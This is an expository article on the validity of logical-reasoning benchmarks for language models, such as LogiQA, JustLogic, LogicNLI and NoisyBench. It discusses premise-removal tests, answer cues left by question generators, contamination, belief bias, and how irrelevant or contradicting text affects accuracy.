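### Checking that the answer follows

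A conclusion follows from a set of premises if no possible situation makes every premise true and the conclusion false. One such situation, called a counterexample, rules out an answer option, however plausible the option is.

In LogiQA's salary question, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. Two sets of salaries settle which option follows.

| Salaries of David, Jack and Mark | Jack earns more than Mark | David and Mark earn the same | Someone supervises a person who earns more | Someone supervises a person who earns less |
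|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 7 | false | false | true | true |
| 10, 7, 5 | true | false | false | true |

Both rows satisfy the premises, and each of the three wrong options is false in at least one of them. "Jack earns more than Mark", the option people would normally expect to be true, is false when the salaries are 10, 5 and 7. The right option must be true because David himself supervises someone who earns less than he does.

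In the dormitory question, the solver has to pick the missing premise. The stated premise is that no one in area A is a textile worker, and the conclusion is that some people in workshop B live outside area A. To check the options, the builder adds each one to the stated premise and looks for a case where both are true but the conclusion is false. One case rules out all three wrong options. Suppose Ann, who isn't a textile worker, lives in area A and is the only person in workshop B, while Tom, the only textile worker, lives and works elsewhere. Then some textile workers don't work in workshop B, some people in workshop B aren't textile workers, and some residents of area A work in workshop B, but the conclusion is false because everyone in workshop B lives in area A. The right option, that some textile workers work in workshop B, guarantees the conclusion because those workers can't live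 in area A.

When the possibilities are finite, a program can try all of them. One LogiQA question concerns six footballers, U to Z, each of whom is either on the field or off it, which gives 2⁶ = 64 line-ups. Exactly one of V and X plays, V plays if U does, W plays only if X does, and W must play if Y and Z both do. The question also states that U and Z are playing. V must therefore play, which rules out X and so W. Without W, Y and Z can't both play, so Y is off. Only one of the 64 line-ups satisfies all the conditions, and only the right option (V on, Y off) is true in it.

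At least one official LogiQA answer fails this check. In the schooling question, the official answer is that a country that wants to stand out should strengthen its basic schools. But according to the passage, basic schools are necessary only for raising education to a new stage, and standing out requires only strong education, so a country whose education is already strong is a counterexample. The examiners evidently expect candidates to treat having strong education and raising education to a new stage as equivalent.

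Another LogiQA passage defines children's products as those intended for play or use by children aged 12 or younger, and asks which of four things qualifies. The right option is comic books suitable for children of about ten. RoBERTa chose bumper cars that children love, and Liu and colleagues explain that it matched words with the passage and ignored the age limit. But the age limit alone doesn't determine the answer. A test-taker also has to know that children read comic books and that reading counts as use. Another option, milk powder for infants up to one year old, also meets the age limit. To reject it, the test-taker has to decide that drinking milk isn't "use", which the definition doesn't specify.

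Some outside knowledge is unavoidable in ordinary language. Even the step from "David earns more than Jack" to "Jack earns less than David" depends on the meanings of "more" and "less". Builders have to decide what counts as vocabulary and what counts as outside knowledge, and researchers have judged the same datasets differently. Liu and colleagues think LogiQA relies little on outside knowledge. *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists both LogiQA and ReClor as needing plenty of it. The paper concludes that a poor score on either dataset doesn't show that a model is bad at logic, since the model may lack the knowledge instead.

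### Taking the premises away

Checking that the premises are necessary requires a partial-input test that leaves them out. RoBERTa's result on LogiQA is weak evidence, because the model had barely learned the task even with the passages. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4, which has far more knowledge. GPT-4 received each question and its answer options without the premises. The prompt also included a few examples of the format and an instruction to answer from its own knowledge.

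Chen and colleagues ran this no-premises test on five benchmarks. In CLUTRR, the model names the relation between two family members mentioned in a short story, choosing from 16 possibilities. People wrote the logic passages in FOLIO, and a program generated those in ProofWriter and JustLogic. In all three, the model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain.

The raw scores aren't directly comparable, because the chance levels differ. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, so

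*k* = (accuracy − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

| Benchmark | Chance level | GPT-4 without premises | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0% | 52.1% | 36% |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 40.0% | 10% |
| ProofWriter | 33.3% | 37.0% | 6% |
| CLUTRR | 6.3% | 8.3% | 2% |
| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% | 1% |

GPT-4 behaved as if it knew the answers to more than a third of the LogiQA 2.0 questions without seeing the passages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to human question writers, who tend to make the right answer agree with reality. One FOLIO question, for example, is about which country won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. Programs that generate questions such as whether Gary is not red don't have this tendency.

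The gap between LogiQA 2.0 and the generated sets holds when the model or prompt changes. Meta's Llama3-70B scored 48.3% on LogiQA 2.0 without premises. The original prompt told models that the answer options were about equally common. When Chen and colleagues deleted that hint, GPT-4 still scored 25.4 points above chance on LogiQA 2.0. The order of the three generated sets does change with the model and prompt. Without the hint, GPT-4's distance from chance rose from 0.4 to 2.7 points on JustLogic and was 0.7 points on CLUTRR.

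### Why LogiQA's answers are guessable

Without the premises, GPT-4 scores 27 points above chance on LogiQA 2.0. That score could come from remembered facts and expectations about the world, from cues in the options, or from contamination. Any of these could produce the same score, so separating them takes further tests.

To test whether a model is using remembered facts, a benchmark builder can keep the logic of each question but replace its subject matter with invented names and terms. Knowledge of schools or salaries then stops helping, so a model that relied on it should score lower without the premises. Another test uses questions whose sensible-looking option is wrong. A model that relies on expectations should choose that option, such as "Jack earns more than Mark", when it can't see the passage.

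A benchmark builder can test for cues by rewording the options without changing their meaning, or by training a small model with little world knowledge on the options alone. RoBERTa picked up only weak cues in the original LogiQA, but a larger model might have learned exam writers' general habits from the many exams in its training data.

Questions newer than the model should be free of contamination. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of twelve logic test sets, includes 1,354 questions from China's 2022 civil service exams, converted to LogiQA 2.0's format. When given the passages, GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 and 58.49% on the newer questions. Liu, Teng and colleagues read the drop as a sign of limited exposure to the newer data, which they think reduces the concern about contamination. That is true of the new questions, but contamination of the old ones would also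 produce such a drop.

GPT-4 may have scored lower on the newer questions because they are different. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the older material fell further, from 48.76% to 33.22%, and contamination can't easily explain that, since its pre-training predates LogiQA. Fine-tuning could have taught it the habits of the older questions' writers, but GPT-4 had no such training. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 85.70% on the old questions and 86.30% on the new ones. The 2022 questions are therefore not much harder for a strong reasoner, unless QwQ-32B was trained on both sets, which are older than it is. A more direct test would give the 2022 questions, without their passages, to a model from before their release. If that model lacked the advantage GPT-4 has without the passages, contamination would be the likely source.

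The size of the problem also depends on how well the model does with the passages. If 72.25% is a fair estimate of GPT-4's usual score on LogiQA 2.0, the model keeps 57% of its margin above chance when the passages are removed. This percentage is rough because the scores with and without passages come from different studies with different prompts.

Removing every premise is also a coarse test, because a question might need only some of them. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a finer method for linguistic puzzles, in which a solver works out the answer from a set of examples. The method identifies the examples that a puzzle's structure depends on and deletes them one at a time. Current models seldom declined to answer the damaged puzzles and often answered them correctly. The paper does not infer memorization from this, since partial knowledge or a good guess could also produce a right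 answer.

### Letting a program write the questions

A dataset builder can try to make the premises both sufficient and necessary by having a program generate the questions. The program starts from a logical structure that determines the answer, then fills it with content that has no regular connection with reality. ProofWriter's passages consist of sentences such as "The bald eagle is not rough" and rules about who chases whom, so knowledge about eagles doesn't help answer the questions.

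The content still has to be neutral in practice, so that the answer doesn't depend on outside knowledge. CLUTRR's stories don't state the rules of kinship, so a model needs a small, fixed body of outside knowledge, such as the rule that a woman's grandfather is also her brother's grandfather.

Tian and colleagues built their dataset, LogicNLI, so that background knowledge and word associations would help as little as possible. The premises of one question are that Harold is distinct, that Alan is grieving if anyone is distinct, that Harold is alive exactly when Alan is grieving, and that nobody alive is grieving. Together they imply that Harold isn't grieving. The meanings of the adjectives don't matter, and the test questions use different names and adjectives from the training questions, so learning associations between particular names and adjectives doesn't help.

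LogicNLI has the three usual answers of natural language inference and a fourth, "paradox", for statements that the premises both prove and disprove. Tian and colleagues added it so that a model can't stop after finding one line of reasoning. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on data that included "paradox", it could confirm every step of the proof for 53.1% of the six-step questions it got right, compared with 0.9% when the training data didn't include that answer. But "paradox" conflicts with the counterexample check. If the premises prove both a statement and its negation, no situation makes all the premises true, and by the standard definition every statement follows from them. So LogicNLI's other labels for those premises make sense only as a record of what the rules prove step by step.

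### How JustLogic builds a question

Generated sets usually have simple, repetitive language, and Chen and colleagues wanted one with the vocabulary of real text. Their program works backwards from the conclusion. It picks a logical form for the conclusion, such as a plain statement or an "either … or", and then one of seven textbook argument forms that could prove it. For example, modus ponens derives *q* from "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, and modus tollens derives "not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". To lengthen the argument, the program gives some randomly chosen premises their own supporting arguments. It stops when it has used the planned number of argument forms, which Chen and colleagues call the proof size.

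Suppose the conclusion is "not *p*" and the proof size is two. By modus tollens, the conclusion follows from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". The program then replaces "not *q*" with premises that prove it, such as "either *r* or not *q*" and "not *r*". The reader sees only these two premises and "if *p* then *q*", and has to work out "not *q*".

The program replaces the letters with sentences only at this point. It draws the sentences at random from GenericsKB-Best, a collection of general statements about the world, and adds varied phrases that mean "if", "or" and "not". In one passage, the premises are that if sound travels through different kinds of matter, then every soul is a candidate for immortality, and that it is a misconception that every soul is one. By modus tollens, it follows that sound doesn't travel through different kinds of matter. The right answer contradicts physics,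 so a model that uses its knowledge of sound gets the question wrong.

The question then gives a statement to judge as true, false or uncertain. The statement is the conclusion, its negation, or one from outside the argument. JustLogic has 7,000 questions, 1,000 at each proof size from one to seven, and 1,050 of them form the test set.

Because the program records each question's structure, Chen and colleagues could run the exhaustive check from the football example on the whole dataset. In all 7,000 questions, the premises are consistent and the recorded conclusion follows from them. No "true" answer follows from only some of the premises, so every premise is needed. The official label agreed with the check for 99.6% of questions, all but 28.

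Checking the logic doesn't guarantee that the English matches it. *QMFOL* (2026), another generated benchmark, translates formulas into text and back to check whether they agree. Mistakes in the two translations could cancel out, so its creators also read 50 questions by hand and found no inconsistencies. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound). Models also did better on some *QMFOL* topics than on others when the logical structure was identical, so content can affect accuracy even when the premises are sufficient.

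### What models score on JustLogic

GPT-5.5 has the best result on JustLogic, 88.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 82.0% and DeepSeek R1 at 80.9%. All three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4o, which lacks that training, scored 65.6%. People averaged 73.0%, but only 18 took part and each answered seven questions, so the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 80%. On the 42 questions that people answered, DeepSeek R1 was the only model whose lead over people was statistically significant.

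Accuracy varied a great deal depending on which answer was correct. GPT-4o-mini was right on 94.3% of the questions where the correct answer was "uncertain" and 25.3% of those where it was "true". It answered "uncertain" to 67.7% of the questions, although that was correct for only 34.9%. Even GPT-5.5 was about ten percentage points more accurate on the "uncertain" questions than on the others.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Most models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, and only nine met a minimum standard based on random answering. A model can score points by favouring one answer even when the premises are sufficient, so a benchmark should report accuracy separately for each correct answer.

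### The cue in JustLogic

In the latest version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that their program put a cue into the data. When the right answer is "true" or "false", the statement is the conclusion or its negation, so its content must appear in the passage. When the answer is "uncertain", the program drew the statement from elsewhere, so its content usually doesn't appear in the passage. The longest run of words that the statement shares with the passage averages more than ten words for "true" and "false" questions and 2.5 for "uncertain" ones.

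A rule that does no reasoning can therefore answer "uncertain" if the statement's content is missing from the passage, and otherwise choose "true" or "false" by whether the statement has a negative phrase around it. This rule scores 71.8% using the text alone and 79.6% using the program's record of which sentence is which. The second score is higher than those of seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested.

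The statement itself contains a second cue. The program wraps almost all "true" and "false" statements in a phrase such as "it is not the case that", but only 37.9% of the "uncertain" ones. A rule that uses only this wording scores 66.4%. A simple classifier trained on the statements alone scores 63.2%.

GPT-4 scored 33.7% from the same part of the question, because it had no labelled examples to learn the cue from. A benchmark builder who wants to show that the premises are necessary should therefore run the test with both a knowledgeable model and a model trained on the benchmark. Training on more of the text can also hide a cue. The same kind of classifier scored only 38.4% when its input also included the passage.

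Chen and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score the cue explains by rescoring the models on questions where the cue can't help. The last column below covers the 214 test questions that the 79.6% rule gets wrong.

| | All questions | "True" and "false" only | Questions the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
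| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cue substantially inflates the weaker models' scores but has very little effect on the strongest model's. GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grows from 24.2 points to 34.1 on the questions the rule gets wrong. They also infer that people didn't use the cue, though the figure behind that inference probably rests on fewer than 30 answers.

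The drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the rule rarely fails on "uncertain" questions. About 194 of the 214 have "true" or "false" as the right answer, and the models are worse at those anyway. GPT-4o's accuracy is 56.7% on "true" questions, 45.1% on "false" and 92.9% on "uncertain". If it did equally well whether or not the rule worked, its expected score on the 214 questions would be

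(97 × 0.567 + 97 × 0.451 + 20 × 0.929) / 214 ≈ 55%

Its actual score was 55.1%. The same calculation gives an expected score of 86% for GPT-5.5, which scored 83.2%, a gap that chance could explain. DeepSeek R1 scored about ten points below its expected score, but researchers had tested it on only about 74 questions, a third of the test set.

Most of the drop therefore reflects the models' skill at "uncertain" questions, and the cue is only one possible reason for that skill. A model that tries to prove the statement, fails, and answers "uncertain" will also do very well on these questions, without noticing which words are missing. Chen and colleagues paired each statement with another question's passage, and GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time. This check can't distinguish these two explanations. "Uncertain" is the correct answer, but the cue would also lead the model to it, because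 a mismatched passage rarely contains the statement.

Better "uncertain" questions would use statements that appear in the passage but that the passage neither proves nor disproves. For example, given "if *p* then *q*" and *q*, a reader can't tell whether *p* is true. Using such statements would remove the overlap cue, but the program would also have to put them in the same phrases as the others, because the wording is a separate cue.

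### Cues in other generated benchmarks

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar problem in CLadder, a popular generator of yes/no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions describe a network of causes, give several probabilities and ask whether an intervention makes an outcome more likely. The intended solution requires working through the network, but for some types of question, comparing the first two probabilities and checking for the word "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough. A standard classifier trained on surface features got 87% right overall.

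Clarke and colleagues then deleted the probabilities from the CLadder questions, which makes the answers impossible to calculate, and strong language models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% chance level. They think the models had probably learned the generator's patterns from the many copies of CLadder data online. Ordinary expectations about cause and effect could also explain part of the margin. The models scored at chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different team, which fits the view that their skill is specific to CLadder. But the simple classifier scored 79.1% there, so some surface patterns carry over from one generator to the other.

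Generating new questions is a good defence against contamination by particular questions, and Chen and colleagues count it among JustLogic's advantages. They acknowledge that a model can still learn patterns in the generator's output. Clarke and colleagues suggest either keeping the generator and its output private or always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public data beside the language models' scores. On JustLogic, the second option would mean reporting the rule that scores 79.6% beside GPT-4o, which scores 65.6%.

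### Whether questions should leave knowledge out

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue in *BoardgameQA* that benchmarks with complete premises don't resemble real use, because people reason with unstated background knowledge. They add that a system could do very well on such benchmarks by translating the text into formulas and passing them to a logic program, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well it performs elsewhere.

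Their dataset therefore deliberately omits some of the information needed to answer. In one question, the dog is in Montreal and a rule applies if the dog is in Canada, so the model has to supply the fact that Montreal is in Canada. Filling other gaps requires arithmetic, the meanings of words (an assassination is a killing) or knowledge of what objects can do (a knife is sharp). The rules can also contradict each other, and the question includes their order of priority.

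Kazemi and colleagues made three versions of the dataset in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the reasoning steps were likely to need unstated knowledge. The accuracy of fine-tuned BERT and T5 fell as this share rose. Google's much larger PaLM, which they prompted or tuned only lightly, scored about the same on all three. More contradictions between rules lowered every model's accuracy. PaLM could evidently supply most of the missing facts, and its errors came from the reasoning.

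That result supports Chen and colleagues' reply. They accept that real reasoning combines deduction with background knowledge and following instructions, and recommend JustLogic as part of a larger set of tests. But if a model fails a question that needs all three, its developers can't tell which one it lacks. Tian and colleagues make the same case for LogicNLI and leave open how models would do in realistic settings. JustLogic is narrower than LogicNLI because it covers only propositional logic, which deals with "if", "or" and "not". It therefore doesn't test the reasoning about "all" and "some" that many LogiQA questions require.

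A benchmark can serve both aims if its builder controls which fact each question omits, as Kazemi and colleagues do. The builder could write each question twice, for example once with "Montreal is in Canada" among the premises and once without it. A model that gets only the complete version right probably lacked the fact or failed to apply it, while one that gets both wrong has trouble with the deduction.

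## Measuring what added outside knowledge does to accuracy

Asking a question with and without "Montreal is in Canada" tests whether a model is missing that one fact, but it doesn't show how other added text affects accuracy. Extra sentences can lower accuracy whatever their content, and a true fact can lead a model away from an answer that follows from the premises. A fuller test also measures these two effects.

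### A test with four conditions

The tester gives a model the same questions four times: as written, with relevant facts added, with irrelevant sentences added, and with added facts that contradict the premises. The table shows these versions for two earlier questions. In LogiQA's salary question, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. In the WinoGrande question, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and one of them "had less time to get ready for school".

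| Added text | Salary question | School question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right answer: someone supervises a person who earns less | Right answer: Robert |
| Relevant fact | "Supervisors in most companies earn more than their staff." Same answer | "Both boys have to be at school by ten." Same answer |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The office has a green door." Same answer | "The school has a green door." Same answer |
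| Contradicting fact | "Jack earns more than David." The answer depends on which statement counts | "Robert's school starts at noon and Samuel's at seven." The answer is now Samuel |

If adding the relevant fact improves accuracy on commonsense questions, this suggests that the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, as in the Montreal example. In a sound logic question, the fact should make no difference, because the premises already determine the answer. If relevant facts greatly improve accuracy on a logic benchmark, many of its questions probably need outside knowledge.

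The irrelevant sentence shows how much extra text alone lowers accuracy. It should be about as long as the relevant fact, so that the difference between the two scores reflects content rather than length.

In the school question, the contradicting fact overrides a default assumption, and a model that still answers "Robert" isn't using what it has read. In the salary question, it makes the premises inconsistent, so every option follows from them. A tester can avoid this problem by stating that the original premises take priority, or by using premises that are consistent with each other but contradict what the model has learned, as in JustLogic's passage about sound.

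A change in the overall score hides how many answers moved. Suppose that out of *n* questions, *a* go from wrong to right when the tester adds the text and *b* go from right to wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

and McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, gives

z = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

On 1,000 questions, a model that gains 60 correct answers and loses 40 scores two percentage points higher, and so does one that gains 30 and loses 10. The z is 2.0 for the first model and 3.2 for the second. The first model is also much less stable, though its score rises by the same amount.

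### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard showed it in people in 1983 with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises about categories. To test for it, researchers need arguments in which validity and believability vary independently.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
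|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air. All dogs are mammals. So all dogs breathe air. | All mammals can fly. All dogs are mammals. So all dogs can fly. |
| Invalid | All mammals breathe air. All dogs breathe air. So all dogs are mammals. | All cats breathe air. All dogs breathe air. So all dogs are cats. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a reasoner who considered only the form would give them the same verdict. Belief and logic agree in the top left and bottom right cells and conflict in the other two.

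A simple model shows what the gap between these cells means. Suppose a language model judges a share *b* of the arguments purely by believability and gets a share *r* of the rest right. Its accuracy is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*r* when belief and logic agree, and (1 − *b*)*r* when they conflict.

The difference is *b*. A model that scores 95% when belief and logic agree and 75% when they conflict would be judging about 20% of the arguments by belief. With the same reasoning, it would score 85% overall if the two kinds of question were equally common, and 93% if belief and logic agreed in 90% of the questions. Belief bias can therefore raise a benchmark score, especially where question writers tend to make the right answer agree with reality, as Chen and colleagues think happened in LogiQA 2.0.

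Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models, like people, are biased toward plausible conclusions when they judge syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work that extended this finding. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the bias in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, which asks which cards a person must turn over to check a rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues then had models choose between plausible and implausible conclusions, and the models favoured the plausible ones whether or not they were valid. In 2025 Balappanawar and colleagues found similar effects in several inference rules of propositional logic, which JustLogic also tests.

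Newer models also show belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a significant bias in most of the models it covers, which did better on problems where logic and intuition agree. Kim and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence about how the bias arises. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they traced how language models process syllogisms and found that the models learn a mechanism that doesn't depend on content. But that mechanism is entangled with world knowledge, so a model can have the right rule and still give a believable but wrong answer.

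SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, made the bias part of the score in its 2026 task on syllogisms. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, a system's accuracy is reduced according to its content effect, CE, which is zero when believability has no influence on its answers:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Even a small content effect (CE) lowers the score sharply. With CE in percentage points, a system that is 90% accurate and has a content effect of 10 scores 90 / (1 + ln 11), or about 26. A system that guessed by coin flip would have 50% accuracy and, on average, no bias, so it would score up to 50. The formula suits a contest meant to reward content-free reasoning, but it poorly summarizes how often a system is right, so a report should give accuracy and content effect separately.

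UFAL-CUNI's entry avoids the bias by having a language model translate the sentences into formulas and a theorem prover, Prover9, check whether the conclusion follows. In the parts of the task that add irrelevant premises, the system also uses the prover to find and remove premises that don't affect validity. The prover uses only the formulas, so beliefs about dogs or mammals can affect the verdict only through a mistake in translation.

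### True and false conclusions in JustLogic

JustLogic can also be used to look for belief bias, because many of its randomly filled arguments have conclusions that are false in the real world. Chen and colleagues compared models' accuracy on true and false conclusions to see whether the false ones confuse models and lower their scores. They tested DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, and two sizes of Llama 3.

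Chen and colleagues found no consistent gap in accuracy between questions with true and false conclusions. On questions that need a single argument form, some models did better when the conclusion was false. When the comparison included longer arguments, false conclusions became relatively harder for GPT-4o and Llama3-70B and relatively easier for o1-mini, while their relative difficulty barely changed for DeepSeek R1 and Llama3-8B. Chen and colleagues conclude that false conclusions don't lower scores.

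This is hard to reconcile with the syllogism results, perhaps partly because of how the researchers sorted the conclusions. They counted every sentence in their source collection as true, so they labelled a plain statement a true conclusion and its negation a false one. But one of those sentences says that every soul is a candidate for immortality, which few readers would call an established fact. Mislabelled conclusions make any real gap between the two groups look smaller.

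The sorting also links false conclusions with negation. Modus tollens and reductio ad absurdum prove negated conclusions, and with the number of argument forms held fixed, their presence lowered accuracy by an average of 8.0 and 10.4 points respectively. The form of the argument could therefore create a gap between true and false conclusions, or it could cancel out or exaggerate the effect of a preference for believable conclusions. The syllogism table avoids this problem because each row keeps the form fixed.

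### Telling the model to use only the premises

Chen and colleagues say the wording of their prompt is one reason for the missing gap in accuracy between true and false conclusions. The prompt tells the model "Do not use your prior knowledge" and to assume that every premise is true. The prompts with solved examples also include cases where the right answer disagrees with reality. Chen and colleagues add that models differ in how well they follow such an instruction, and that a large gap would point to a weakness in following it.

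That explanation is reasonable, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the comparison without the instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown. They also tested models with the premises removed, and Llama3-70B scored 39.0% on JustLogic, against a chance level of 33.3%. They suggest that it is more likely to draw on prior knowledge even when told not to, but the prompt for that test told it to use the knowledge it had.

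A proper test compares accuracy with and without the instruction, both on questions where belief and logic agree and on questions where they conflict. Suppose the instruction raises accuracy on the conflicting questions from 75% to 88% and leaves the others at 95%. That reduces belief bias from about 20% of answers to about 7%. If the instruction raises accuracy equally on both kinds of question, it has probably just made the task clearer. If it lowers accuracy where belief and logic agree, the model may have started to reject sensible answers or to choose "uncertain" too often, so the tester should check accuracy separately for each correct label.

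The instruction makes no sense for WinoGrande, where a model that really used only the sentence would have to decline to answer.

The instruction is appropriate for LogiQA but can lower a model's score. A model that followed it exactly would reject the official answer to the schooling question, because that answer doesn't strictly follow from the passage.

### Irrelevant text

The largest recent test of irrelevant text is NoisyBench, from Lee, Jo and colleagues' *Lost in the Noise* (2026). It uses eleven existing datasets covering questions with retrieved documents, reasoning, model behaviour and the use of software tools. Each question appears in four versions: alone, after a random document, after a random chat between a user and an assistant, and with misleading text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Lee, Jo and colleagues removed the 2.7%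 of cases where the added text might have helped, which left 2,766 questions in each version.

The eleven datasets do not include LogiQA, ReClor or WinoGrande. The closest are the three reasoning tests: BBEH-Mini (hard reasoning puzzles), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives accuracy for two of the seven models.

| Model and test | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
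|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBEH-Mini | 70.2% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, BBEH-Mini | 53.0% | 43.6% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |

Irrelevant text lowered all of these scores, but by very different amounts. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a six-point drop is about two problems. On BBEH-Mini, misleading text halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, a drop far too large to attribute to chance.

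Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model. It is a relative fall in the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which depends heavily on the lowest score. With misleading text, this model's score on one of the tool tests dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%, which pulled the harmonic mean from 32.4 down to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from about 48 to 27, or 45%, which is still a large loss but gives a fairer idea of what happened on a typical dataset.

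Lee and colleagues also say that random text is enough to make models misbehave. They cite drops on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek R1, but in their results table those drops come from the misleading text. With random documents the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%, and with random chats 84.0% and 85.0%. Text that imitates the question may contain something that looks like evidence, so a model that takes account of it isn't necessarily distracted. Removing text that helps doesn't guarantee that the remaining text leaves the right answer unchanged.

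Other results are more consistent with distraction. When the input contained misleading or irrelevant text, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The models also gave disproportionate attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) to the added text, especially when they answered wrongly. Prompts meant to help models cope with such text made little difference. They changed Qwen3-4B's average score from 35.7 to 34.8 with random documents, from 34.8 to 32.6 with random chats, and from 24.6 to 25.0 with misleading text.

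Training helped more. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the model for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly, its average rose from 24.6 to 33.4 with misleading text and from 34.8 to 40.8 with random chats. At least some of the loss therefore came from the model choosing the wrong text to use.

### Facts that contradict what the model remembers

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested what happens when models are given facts to replace their outdated or mistaken ones. They wrote 1,500 multi-step questions, split equally among recent Wikipedia facts, programming and mathematics. One question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. If a model's stored information still lists Rishi Sunak as prime minister, it needs the updated fact for the first step.

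To find out what the model didn't know, they broke each question into the facts it needs and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as known if the model's most common answer was correct. Then they gave the model the full question, once alone and once followed by the facts it had missed. This is a good addition to the four-condition test, because a model can't gain much from facts it already has.

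| Model | Wikipedia: without → with facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 26.2% → 94.1% | 35.8% → 34.7% | 74.1% → 74.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8% → 91.6% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 85.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |

Most of these scores have a 95% margin of error of two to four points. On the Wikipedia questions, the Qwen and GPT models stopped relying on their old facts and got nearly everything right, while the Llama model's score hardly changed. In programming and mathematics, none of the models gained much, and the small drops could be due to chance.

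Feng and colleagues summarize this as a surprisingly limited benefit that sometimes becomes a loss. The summary is accurate for the Llama models and for programming, but it understates the Wikipedia result. It also depends on their main measure, which counts an answer only if it is right and the written reasoning is consistent with every required fact. By that measure, Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 48.3% to 7.1% on mathematics when it had the facts and was allowed to think for longer, while its plain accuracy rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The stricter measure catches lucky answers, such as when a model asked where the president's spouse was born uses a former president whose spouse was born in the same place as the current one's. But a model may also solve a problem soundly without writing down the listed steps, and a benchmark user who cares about correct answers would consider the mathematics result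 an improvement, although Feng and colleagues treat it as a collapse.

In programming, the reasoning of o4-mini, a GPT-4.1-mini counterpart that reasons at length, was consistent with all the necessary facts about the software functions in 77.0% of cases, but only 40.6% of its answers met the stricter standard. Missing facts were therefore not the main reason its programs failed.

The researchers then added irrelevant sentences by mixing in facts that belonged to other questions. When given only the facts each question was missing, Qwen-3 1.7B met the stricter standard on 83.6% of the Wikipedia questions. That fell to 59.3% when the facts for 10 questions were mixed together, and to 22.2% with the facts for all 500. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at about 70% throughout. Irrelevant facts evidently hurt some small models badly and others hardly at all, so a tester can't assume that one model's loss applies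 to the rest.

### When retrieved knowledge helps

The added facts usually come from retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of text and puts the best matches into the model's input. How much this helps depends on whether the collection contains the kind of knowledge the questions need.

In *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019) compared two collections of commonsense knowledge by adding them to a BERT-based system and testing it on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. One collection, ConceptNet, links everyday concepts, for example by recording that dinner is found at a restaurant. The other, ATOMIC, describes what people want, feel and do before and after an event.

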